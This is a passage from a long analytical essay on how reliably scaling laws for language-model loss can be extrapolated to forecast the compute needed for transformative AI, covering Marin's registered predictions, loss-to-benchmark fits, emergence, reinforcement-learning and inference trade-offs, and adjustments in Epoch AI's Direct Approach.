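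Decaying the learning rate reduced the squared error on the test models by 98%, while the method of counting parameters made little difference to it. Porian and colleagues had found that decay barely changed the exponent for the best model size, so a flaw in training that barely affects one use of a scaling law can cause large errors in another.

The test models were eight times larger than the largest in the fit, or about 60 times in compute if data grows in step with model size. When Lourie and colleagues extended the curves further, independent samples of 128 runs gave laws that agreed near the data but had very different floors. This uncertainty could change which of two transformer designs looked better at large scale. The first design places the layers that rescale the network's internal signals before each processing step, and the second places them after. The second appeared to overtake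 the first at untested scales when each design had its own floor, but the first stayed ahead when they shared one. Lourie and colleagues preferred the first design, partly because it scaled better near the data, where the laws are most reliable.

### Predictions for mixture-of-experts models

Marin has since made public forecasts for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The first model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active per token, and took about 10²³ FLOP to train. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the advance prediction as a loss of 2.252, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the result was within 1% of it. A second model, Snowball, took slightly more compute and also finished within 1% of its target, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial,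 2026).

One per cent of 2.252 is 0.023 nats. That is good enough for planning a run, but it is five times the excess loss allowed in the worked example.

The next model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and is trained on 18 trillion tokens. Training takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only active parameters. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of the model's final score on Paloma, a standard collection of text for measuring loss.

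Li and Liu compared Marin's law with their own TabPFN forecast as the large run progressed. Marin's law was based on four smaller runs, with its floor fixed at 1.5 nats. Its average error was 0.058 nats over 14 checkpoints between 3.8% and 14.6% of training. TabPFN's error was 0.079 nats when it used only the small runs, but 0.022 nats when it also used five early measurements from the large run. Much of the improvement came from measuring the run being predicted, which a forecaster of transformative AI can't do. Before the 14 results arrived, Li and Liu froze the forecast that included the early measurements, but they settled the scoring rules after seeing two of the results.

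Their 90% interval for the final loss ran from 1.85 to 2.46 nats. The excess loss above Marin's floor of 1.5 is 2.7 times as large at the top of that interval as at the bottom. The data mixture changed once and the context length increased twice before the run finished on 5 November 2026, so the final loss tests more than the scaling law.

### The record so far

The table lists the tests whose distance is clear. For the small models, the distance assumes that data grew in step with model size.

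| Test | Runs in the fit | Orders of magnitude past the fit | Error | Stated in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | smaller models | about 2 | small, no figure | no |
| GPT-4 | at most 1/10,000 of its compute | 4 | small, no figure | early in the run, published later |
| Llama 3 | 133 runs, up to 10²² FLOP | 3.6 | benchmark only | not a test of text loss |
| Delphi, largest run (Marin) | 81 runs, up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 | within 0.2% | yes |
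| Delphi, team's forecast on seven runs | the same 81 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.018 nats | yes, for the largest run |
| Delphi, Chinchilla law (Li and Liu) | the same 81 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.149 nats | no |
| Small models (Lourie and colleagues) | 4 to 34 million parameters | 1.8 | small after heavy tuning | no |
| Pythia (Zhao and Ren) | 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | up to 0.9 | 5.9% | no |

Many published checks extrapolate less far than any of these. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) tests its law on three runs with twice the maximum compute used in the fit. This is a reasonable way to detect a bad fit, but it extends only 0.3 orders of magnitude beyond the fitted range.

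How far a forecast extrapolates isn't a good guide to its error across projects. The Pythia forecast missed badly over less than one order of magnitude, though performance is harder to forecast on the last words of passages than on average text. The form of the law also affects the error. *Skaling* held back 112 high-compute runs for testing. In the third of those runs nearest the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the Chinchilla law missed by 3.5%, while simple power laws fitted separately at each ratio missed by 0.8%. That is another reason to fit a single curve along the compute-optimal path.

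### Error in the total and in the excess

Reports give the prediction error as a percentage of the total loss. Most of that loss is a floor that scale can't reduce, so the error is a larger percentage of the part that scale can change. At a loss near 2 nats, a 0.2% error is 0.004 nats, almost as large as the excess of 0.0045 that the worked example depends on.

The table applies a 0.2% error in loss at points along the original Chinchilla curve. The last column shows how much more compute a run would need to reach its predicted loss if the actual loss were that much higher.

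| Compute (FLOP) | Total loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) | 0.2% of the total, as a share of the excess | Compute needed to make it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.46 | 0.77 | 0.6% | 1.04 times |
| 10²³ | 2.01 | 0.32 | 1.3% | 1.09 times |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.78 | 0.085 | 4% | 1.3 times |
| 10³⁰ | 1.72 | 0.027 | 13% | 2.2 times |
| 1.1 × 10³⁵ | 1.69 | 0.0045 | 75% | 39 times |

The error in the Delphi test is equivalent to 9% of the compute, which hardly matters, but at the scale of the worked example the same percentage error in loss is equivalent to a factor of 39. If the loss were 0.2% lower than predicted, reaching the target would take about 1/9,000 of the compute. Assuming an error of only 0.2% is also optimistic, because the example is twelve orders of magnitude beyond the run where Marin achieved it.

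Accurate tests narrow the possibilities if the power law with a floor is the right form. The curves in the section on the floor, with floors of 1.59, 1.69 and 1.79 nats, agree at both ends of Hoffmann's fixed budgets, but at 333 times the largest budget they predict losses of 1.88, 1.91 and 1.95 nats. Measuring a run's loss to within 0.004 nats would easily distinguish all three predictions. Even with Kaplan's seed variation of 0.02 nats, a run would probably distinguish the lowest from the highest.

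An accurate prediction can mislead if the fitted law has the wrong form. Suppose a floor of 1.69 nats is added to the invented sum of two power laws from the section on theory, and the fitted line is tested at 333 times the compute of its last run. The line predicts an excess of 0.049 nats, and the true value is 0.062. The discrepancy of 0.012 nats is smaller than both Kaplan's seed variation and the average error of the Delphi forecast. The error in the total is 0.7%, so the developer could announce a prediction accurate to within 1%. Yet the same line underestimates the compute for the worked example's target by twenty orders of magnitude.

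### Selection of results and recipes

A company that misses its predicted loss has little reason to publish the miss. It may fix a bug and start again, or decide that the fit was poor and leave it out of the report. Readers of the GPT-4 report can't tell how many similar predictions OpenAI made for other models, or how those turned out. Announcing a forecast in advance, as Marin does, makes a failure much harder to hide. Releasing the smaller runs also helps, because other researchers can reanalyse them. Reanalyses of Delphi revealed both the poor Chinchilla fit and the failure in *Hinted Scaling Laws*.

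Registering a forecast doesn't remove the selection that happens before it. Dial writes that a registered prediction means something only if the team works on the forecast and launches with "an architecture that we have confidence will scale predictably". For the 535-billion-parameter model, the team wanted a strong reason to depart from the designs of its two earlier runs, because it had evidence that those designs trained stably.

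Pilot runs first exposed several faults in the training recipe. In one small model, the largest spike in the gradient of the token embeddings was about six times the median. Raising one learning rate by a factor of 1.2 increased that ratio to 60, and raising it by a factor of 1.4 increased it to 700, so the team changed how it trained the embeddings. The loss also blew up when a model was trained on unusually many tokens without a penalty on large outputs, so the team kept the penalty. Neither episode counts as a failed prediction, because the team fixed the recipe before registering a prediction.

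This is sound engineering, and the successful predictions still count. Whoever trains a model at 10³⁰ FLOP will presumably also choose a recipe that scales smoothly in pilot runs, so past results from carefully chosen recipes may be the right comparison for that forecast. But this selection works only if the pilot runs are large enough to reveal a recipe's faults. The successes therefore show that a skilled team can find a recipe that stays predictable for two to four more orders of magnitude, but not how likely a recipe picked today is to stay predictable for thirteen.

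### Tested and required distances

The worked example extrapolates 13.6 orders of magnitude beyond Hoffmann's largest fixed budget, more than three times as far as the GPT-4 test. The gap is wider when measured by excess loss. With the original Chinchilla exponent, excess loss falls 2.4-fold over the range of the Delphi test, fourfold over that of the GPT-4 test and 120-fold over that of the worked example.

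Regression formulas can't reliably extend the known errors to the untested range. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated data resembling the Pythia runs and found that standard confidence intervals contained the true result too rarely beyond the fitted range. Mlodozeniec and Frei's near-optimal fits to the Delphi runs also give considerably different predictions at just 300 times the compute of the largest run.

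Forecasts nearer to current scale are more likely to be accurate. A company that has carefully fitted a scaling law to its own runs of up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to extrapolate 3.3 orders of magnitude to reach 10³⁰ FLOP, which is less than OpenAI did for GPT-4. The worked example would require extrapolating 8.3 orders of magnitude from the same starting point.

Several successful short extrapolations don't show that a single long one will succeed. OpenAI didn't predict GPT-4 with the constants that Kaplan's team had published three years earlier, and Marin fitted a new law when it moved from Delphi to mixture-of-experts models. Each time, the developers changed the recipe, trained new pilot runs and extrapolated again from a higher starting point, whereas a forecast at 10³⁵ FLOP has to cover the whole distance with one fit.

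## From predicted loss to predicted ability

If a forecaster knew exactly what loss a training run of 10³⁵ FLOP would reach, they would still have to work out what a model with that loss could do. Barnett and Besiroglu's k-performance is one way to do this. A more common way is to fit a second curve relating loss to scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), then extend it to losses that no model has reached.

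A model can acquire an ability, or fail to, with almost no effect on its loss, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. The length of this second extrapolation in nats is therefore a poor guide to changes in ability. The Chinchilla law puts compute-optimal losses between 3.09 and 2.23 nats over Hoffmann's fixed budgets, and the worked example's target is only 0.54 nats below that range.

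### How closely scores follow loss

In the most convenient case, the score on a task is a straight-line function of a transformed loss:

y = a·e^(c·x) + b

Here y is the score and x is the model's prediction error on validation text, which is kept out of training. Researchers fit a, b and c separately for each task.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores can be predicted from loss. They re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested language models in 2024, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, showed no trend, were very noisy, or stayed flat before rising steeply. Many of these 28 were tests that developers use routinely.

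The 39% comes from one collection of models, so it isn't a general rate. It also counts every task with a steep rise as a failure, although an S-shaped curve might have predicted some of those rises.

The relationship between loss and score also depends on the validation text. Lourie and colleagues found that changing this text can change whether models trained on C4 or on RedPajama, another large collection, look better. When they measured loss on C4, both groups had the same relationship between loss and score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which corpus looked better. This is probably because RedPajama contains code, which lowers a model's loss on code without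 improving its conversation much.

Whether a trend appears also depends on the number of answer choices and the range of losses tested. Ten of Gadre's tasks also appear in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's, where the questions had more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend did appear over the wider range covered by Gadre's models.

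### Predicting scores without the loss

A forecaster can also skip the loss and fit scores directly to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with the model suite that Mlodozeniec and Frei later reanalysed. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α

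Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. Each benchmark has its own A and α. Q follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, staying near zero, then climbing, then levelling off towards 100%.

The law, fitted to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) and 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Caballero's formula with one bend had an average error of 2.5 points.

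In a separate comparison, the direct law's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average. Two-stage methods, which first predict the loss on the correct answers and then convert it to accuracy, were off by 4.4 points with a straight-line conversion and 4.7 with an S-curve. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the second stage amplifying any error in the first.

These results conflict less with the 39% than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and data mixture fixed, chose popular benchmarks, and excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance. Their formula can fit a task on which scores start improving late, if some of the fitted runs come after the improvement starts. They also extrapolated by less than one order of magnitude.

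The data mixture was essential. A second series of models, trained on C4 alone with budgets up to the same 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, improved predictably on eight general tests but stayed at the level of guessing on mathematics and code, which C4 barely covered.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network instead of a fixed formula. They trained it on the records of 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network takes a model's scores from the first 20% of a run, along with the probabilities the model assigned to about 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the model's later scores. Its average error on 66 classification tasks was 1.99 points.

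They compared this with S-shaped curves that convert loss to accuracy, using the true future loss as input. The curves still missed by 3.56 points on average. This comes close to directly measuring the error that would remain if the loss forecast were exact, and it is a large error for small models, whose scores don't vary much. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, the error was 3.6 points. Always guessing the average score from the training data would have given an error of 3.9 points.

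About 90% of the network's improvement over the S-curves came from replacing them with a flexible predictor that used the model's earlier scores, and 10% came from the individual token probabilities. Adding average loss to the earlier scores did not improve the predictions. The network also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on a different architecture, where the S-curves' errors were about four times as large as on familiar models. But it needs data from the first fifth of a run, so it cannot predict the results of a run that hasn't started.

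### Sudden gains

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed, a pattern they called emergence. If the jump lies beyond the largest measured model, the measured scores are flat and don't indicate that it will happen. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric often creates the jump.

To illustrate, suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each depending on one decisive token, and the model gets credit only if all 20 are right. Suppose also that one in every thousand tokens of ordinary text is decisive in this way. The table shows what happens as the model's probability of choosing each decisive token correctly rises.

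| Probability of each step | Whole answer correct | Surprise of the correct steps (nats) | Contribution to average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 13.9 | 0.00069 |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 7.1 | 0.00036 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2.1 | 0.00011 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1.0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 | 0.00001 |

Between the first two rows, the model improves considerably, but the pass rate barely changes. A researcher who measured the surprise of the correct steps would have seen it halve and could have predicted the later success. Krajewski's formula behaves the same way. If each step follows −ln p = A/C^α and the steps are independent, then n steps follow −ln Q = nA/C^α. The exponent stays the same, but accuracy takes off at a higher compute budget. If α is 0.3, a task with ten times as many steps would need about 2,000 times the compute for the same accuracy.

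Changing the metric doesn't always remove the jump. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". The smoother metric also requires a correct answer to score against. Nobody has one for a scientific discovery that hasn't been made, so a forecaster of transformative AI can't check whether today's models are getting closer to making one. Even when the choice of metric explains the jump, the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right.

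The last column of the table is a problem for forecasts based on loss. The model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding while its loss falls by less than 0.0007 nats, about a thirtieth of the variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between random seeds. Two models with the same overall loss could differ by that much in their loss on this skill if the weaker one does better elsewhere.

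### A benchmark forecast from 2020

Lukas Finnveden made an early forecast of this kind in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), and it can now be compared with results. He took the scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper and grouped the tests into 11 categories. He rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result, which he sometimes had to estimate. He plotted the scores against the logarithm of loss, fitted straight lines and S-curves, and used Kaplan's formula for N and D to convert each future loss into compute.

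Finnveden couldn't use model size directly. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than was optimal for the small ones according to Kaplan's laws, so the small models were unusually good for their size. Plotting performance against loss avoids this problem if models with equal loss are equally able, whatever their size and amount of training data. Finnveden thought this was reasonable to assume on average.

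Most categories improved at similar rates, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat and then rose fast. He suspected that these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the trick. He took the steady improvement in the other categories as a reason to expect fewer surprises in broad ability.

Finnveden concluded that near-optimal scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and that five or six would more likely than not be enough. That means at least about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably no more than 3 × 10²⁹. He lowered the estimate by about one order of magnitude to allow for better software and possible shortages of data.

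Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens with about eight times GPT-3's compute, was the first check on the extrapolation. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added it to the old graph without refitting the curves. The average score was on trend, as were common sense and reading tasks. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was above trend, while question answering and sentence completion were below. Finnveden cautioned that the average depends on arbitrary weights. He also found the on-trend result mildly disappointing, because he expected two years of algorithmic progress to have put PaLM above the curve.

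GPT-4 was trained with about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and OpenAI published its scores on only four of the original benchmarks. Finnveden added these scores in 2023, using the Chinchilla law to estimate GPT-4's loss, and their average was again on trend. GPT-4 did better than expected on grade-school science questions and worse on two of the other three benchmarks. By then he considered all four almost saturated, so they would be of little use for assessing later models.

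The predictions of average scores have therefore held up well over nearly two orders of magnitude, although scores on individual tests were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than predicted. Finnveden expected a model with near-optimal scores to be able to automate work such as customer service and routine research assistance, but probably not most of the economy. He also thought the benchmarks gave little direct evidence about long-term planning or new scientific ideas, which are more relevant to forecasting transformative AI.

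### How much a fall in loss is worth

Whether scaling looks efficient depends on how one values a fall in loss. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, uses Kaplan's exponents to argue that scaling is inefficient. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss. Since loss falls as C^(−0.050), where C is compute, compute must rise as the 20th power of accuracy, and halving the loss from 6 to 3 nats takes about a million times as much compute. Data must rise as the 11th power of accuracy and parameters as the 13th. Ord notes that computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it requires grow that steeply.

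The factor of a million comes from applying a pure power law to the total loss. If the Chinchilla law is right, a model at 3 nats can never halve its loss, because the floor is above 1.5 nats. It could halve its excess loss, the part above the floor, with about 90 times as much compute, using the original exponent.

The essay gives a similar figure for the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which multiplied compute by about 70. If all three models had followed the Chinchilla curve, each step would have removed nearly half of the excess loss. People found both steps striking, which supports the opposite view, that small falls in loss bring large gains in ability. The worked example is about four and a half such steps beyond a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and together those steps would lower the loss by only 0.08 nats.

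Ord accepts much of this view. He describes the scaling laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", but adds that financial returns and other real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical measures. If a model becomes good enough to replace a large share of human work, even an enormous training bill could be worth paying. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that returns that look poor on a graph might still be very valuable if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. The response leaves open whether thresholds like this exist.

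Past gains are weak evidence of how useful the next 0.08 nats of improvement would be, because people judged the value of each earlier reduction in loss after seeing the model. Some of the remaining excess loss may come from mistakes in reasoning, and some from failing to predict obscure names and dates. A model that corrected only the second kind of error would have a lower loss but be about as useful as before.

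### Reinforcement learning and inference

Scaling laws for loss describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also use more compute at inference, when the model answers, for instance by having it write out a long chain of reasoning first.

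Spending half the training budget on reinforcement learning would matter little to the worked example, because it would only halve pretraining in an estimate that is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Reinforcement learning causes a bigger problem by making loss a poor guide to ability. It rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have written them, so it can make a model more useful while making its text less like human text. Barnett and Besiroglu's judge might then recognize the model as a machine more quickly even though it had become a better scientist.

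In October 2025, Ord estimated how the three kinds of compute compare. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model, showing accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Increasing reinforcement learning compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart that included o3, the next model, was consistent with this, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase.

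Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many orders of magnitude more compute as inference does for the same gain. Ord combined this with estimates by Jones and by Epoch AI that 100 times more pretraining gives about the same gain as 1,000 times more inference. Matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, would then take a million times more reinforcement learning.

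The early increases in reinforcement-learning compute were cheap because they started from so little. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase from o1 to o3 might have raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. By July 2025, Grok 4 had apparently used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to a chart from xAI. From there, another tenfold increase would multiply the total training cost by 5.5. Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that further progress from compute would come mainly from inference, which developers pay for each time someone uses the model.

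The million-fold figure depends on a chain of rough conversions, and OpenAI had removed the compute values from the o1 charts. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 30,000. The slopes may also be too pessimistic because they come from increasing reinforcement learning alone, whereas a developer could enlarge the pretrained model at the same time.

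A commenter disputed Ord's further claim that the gains from pretraining had slowed, noting that GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute and scored about ten times as high on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. Ord answered that the jump was still less impressive than earlier ones, and that he had no reason to think the loss curve itself had failed. He suggested that a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep getting better at prediction without becoming more capable. Krajewski's C4 models showed a similar pattern on mathematics and code.

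Inference costs can also fall quickly when the recipe changes. In the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord says that a preview of o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that his ten-year-old can do in minutes. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task. A curve fitted to one generation of reasoning models would have badly overestimated that price.

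Krajewski and colleagues offer a formula that covers training and one simple form of inference together. It predicts Q, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a programming problem is correct:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α·ln C + β·ln k + δ·ln C·ln k

The constants α and β are negative here because more training and more attempts both reduce failures. The last term allows extra attempts to help a well-trained model more than a poorly trained one, as they did in the experiments. When fitted to runs of less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP with up to 32 attempts, the formula missed the held-out results by 2.8 points on average. It applies when something can pick out the correct attempt, as tests can for a program, but a scientific paper usually has no such test.

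With a trade-off like this, the amount of training computation required depends on how much computation is used per answer. At the rate Ord used, a developer could cut the worked example's training run from 10³⁵ to 10³³ FLOP and maintain the same performance by using a thousand times more computation per answer. But that rate comes from systems trained with far less computation than either run, so applying it to them is another long extrapolation.

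## How compute forecasts allow for the curve being wrong

Because the curve may fail beyond the data, some forecasters call their result an upper bound, some widen or shift the final distribution, and some update it on what existing AI models can do. Barnett's 2023 post introducing the Direct Approach, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, lists naive extrapolation over many orders of magnitude among the method's weaknesses. Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting, but suspected existing forecasting models were even worse.

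### An upper bound that can be too low

Barnett and Besiroglu's upper bound still holds if developers find a method that takes less compute than imitating scientists. But if the curve is too steep, imitation takes more compute than calculated, and the bound may be too low.

The bend at 10²⁶ FLOP considered earlier raises the compute needed to reach the target from 10³⁵ to more than 10³⁹ FLOP. A fitted floor that is 0.1 nats too high makes the estimate about a hundred times too low. If the curve levels off more than 0.0045 nats above the entropy of the text, no amount of compute reaches the target.

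The true requirement could still be below 10³⁵ FLOP in all three cases, because imitation may use more compute than necessary to produce a competent scientist. The forecast would then hold only because a more efficient method exists, and the curve can't show how much less compute that method needs. Epoch AI's 5/7 adjustment allows for a more efficient method but not for a curve that is too steep.

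Barnett also reached a personal bound by a simpler method. He asked how long a text the Chinchilla model could write coherently. Someone who answers "a tweet, but not a short blog post" implies a slowdown factor between 10 and 50, and can follow the curves for those factors up to the length of a paper. For one average paper, factors of 10 and 50 give about 10³⁶ and 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, respectively. Barnett concluded from this that 10⁴⁰ FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound, with a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵. Starting from a real model's writing corrects for some errors in the height of the curve, but extrapolating beyond that model still depends on the slope.

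### Wide inputs around a fixed curve

The original forecast has a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude, even with the curve held fixed. A spread this wide covers many errors in the curve by accident. For example, the bend at 10²⁶ FLOP moves the median by 4.4 orders of magnitude, well within one standard deviation.

That bend still doubles the chance of needing more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, from 24% to 48%. The accidental protection would also shrink if someone ran the experiments that Barnett and Besiroglu recommend for measuring k and the slowdown. Those experiments would narrow the distribution without making the curve more reliable, so the forecast could become more confident and less accurate.

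*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* suggests a separate allowance for the simplicity of web text, such as adding two orders of magnitude to the estimate. It cites evidence that different kinds of data have very different coefficients but similar exponents. Two orders of magnitude would cover a doubling of the excess loss at every scale. A fairly small drop in the exponent, from 0.154 to 0.134, would use up the whole allowance if the two curves agree at the top of Hoffmann's fixed budgets.

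The same essay applies a broader discount to its dates. Its author expected transformative AI within 15 years of 2023 if nothing major interfered and his basic beliefs were correct. After allowing for delays, regulation and errors in the model, he put the median at 2045 and the probability of arrival before 2100 at 78%. Epoch AI's final model gave a 91% probability of arrival by 2100. A general discount can cover errors that nobody has thought of, but readers can't tell how much of it allows for the curve being wrong.

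### Updating on runs that fell short

The unadjusted distribution put about 7% of its probability below 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers had already reached. A commenter on Barnett's post noticed that an early version gave a 12% chance that transformative AI had already arrived, and only an 11% chance that it would arrive between then and 2027. Barnett replied that he had chosen the inputs without looking at what they implied about the past, and didn't know the best way to correct them.

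Cutting off everything below 10²⁵ FLOP would leave a sharp edge there, although a failure at 10²⁵ also makes 2 × 10²⁵ less plausible. In the published version, Barnett and Besiroglu treat the arrival of transformative AI as a Poisson process, in which an event has some chance of occurring at every moment. The rate depends on the size of the largest training run so far:

λ(C) = (C/C₁)^0.3 arrivals per year

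C₁ is the compute at which the expected rate is one arrival per year. Its prior is the compute distribution from the Direct Approach. The exponent of 0.3 comes from Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which describes it as a smoothing setting. With this exponent, each tenfold increase in compute doubles the rate.

If the largest run stays at C_i for t_i years, the probability of seeing no transformative AI over the whole period is

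exp[−Σ t_i·(C_i/C₁)^0.3]

Epoch AI used eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵. The table shows how likely this history is for several values of C₁.

| C₁ (FLOP) | Expected arrivals over the 11 years | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.5 | 22% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.39 | 68% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.05 | 95% |
| 10³⁵ | 0.002 | 99.8% |

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each C₁ by the figure in the last column. The new requirement distribution then comes from the chance that transformative AI arrives within one year at each level of compute. Applied to the distribution reconstructed from the report's percentiles, this procedure cuts the probability of a requirement below 10²⁵ FLOP from 7% to about 2%. The median rises only from 1.1 × 10³⁵ to about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Adding three more years at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would raise the median to a little over 10³⁶,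 or higher if the newer runs counted for more because of better algorithms.

The update removes an absurd result at the low end, but it can't test the curve, because a run that fails to transform the economy raises C₁ by the same amount whether its loss matched the prediction or missed it badly.

### Putting a number on a break

In Epoch AI's interactive model, each simulated curve has a single exponent throughout. A forecaster could add a break in the curve by choosing how likely it is and how it changes the exponent.

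If the curve has a 5% chance of breaking in each order of magnitude, as in the earlier example, the odds of reaching the worked example's target without a break are about even. If the first break permanently lowers the exponent by 0.05, the compute required rises by 1.8 orders of magnitude on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the break halves the exponent instead, the average increase is 3.8 orders of magnitude. If it flattens the curve entirely, there is about a 50% chance that scaling up will never reach the target.

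The inputs are guesses, but a reader can at least see them and change them.

### The argument from persistence

Barnett and Besiroglu describe scaling laws as fairly robust because they persist across many orders of magnitude. The intuition is that a regularity that has lasted this long will probably last somewhat longer. In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave a mathematical version of this intuition for predicting how long things will last.

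Suppose a scaling law holds over some total number of orders of magnitude, and the measurements stop at a random point along that range. They are then equally likely to have covered any fraction of it. If they have covered n orders, at least m more remain whenever that fraction is below n/(n + m), so

P(at least m more orders) = n/(n + m)

Hoffmann's fixed compute budgets cover 2.7 orders of magnitude, and the worked example extrapolates another 13.6. The formula divides the measured range by the total range, which gives 2.7/16.3, or 17%. For an extrapolation of only one order of magnitude, it gives 2.7/3.7, or 73%.

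The estimated chance that the curve holds depends on which measurements are included. Kaplan's claimed range of eight orders of magnitude, with 14 left to extrapolate, gives 36%. Delphi's range of 4.5 orders, including its held-out runs, gives 27%. Combining Kaplan's smallest models with GPT-4 extends the range to 12.3 orders, with 9.7 left, and gives 56%, but this treats several different training recipes as one curve.

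A more serious objection is that orders of magnitude of compute are not random draws. Measurements stop where budgets run out, and researchers often set the starting point by leaving out models too small to fit the trend. Neighbouring orders also share the same causes, so ten of them aren't ten independent successes. If someone had tested Stokes's drag law over six orders of magnitude, ending at a Reynolds number of 0.1, the formula would give a 67% chance that the law holds for three more. But at a Reynolds number of 1, only one order further, the law is already 19% off, and timing more spheres at lower speeds would not change that.

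The estimated probability also depends mostly on the choice of a logarithmic scale. If the measurements instead stop at a random point on a linear scale of compute, the probability that the power law continues from 3 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10³⁵ FLOP is about 3 in 10¹⁴. There are good reasons to use a logarithmic scale, but they come from theories of why power laws appear, and those theories differ on where the power law should end.

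The formula therefore works best as a check on overconfidence. Someone who is 95% sure that the power law will hold for another 13.6 orders of magnitude needs a reason beyond the fact that it has held so far.

### Algorithmic progress

A scaling law describes a single training recipe, but developers keep changing the recipes they use. If a new recipe reaches every loss with a third of the compute, the curve keeps its shape and moves 0.48 orders of magnitude to the left. Forecasters count this shift as a gain in effective compute.

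Epoch AI took its baseline rate of algorithmic progress from image classification, where researchers had halved the compute needed for a given performance about every nine months, or 0.4 orders of magnitude per year. It multiplied this rate by a factor for the difference between vision models and transformative models, and used a staff poll to set a ceiling on total progress. In the simulation's code, the median rate is about 0.37 orders of magnitude per year, and the median ceiling is about 5.2 orders of magnitude above the algorithms of 2023.

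Forethought quotes later Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fourfold each year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. Effective compute therefore grows 12-fold each year, or tenfold about every 11 months. At that pace, if the curve underestimates the compute needed by a factor of 100, the predicted date moves back by less than two years. Once growth in spending or efficiency slows, the same error causes a much longer delay.

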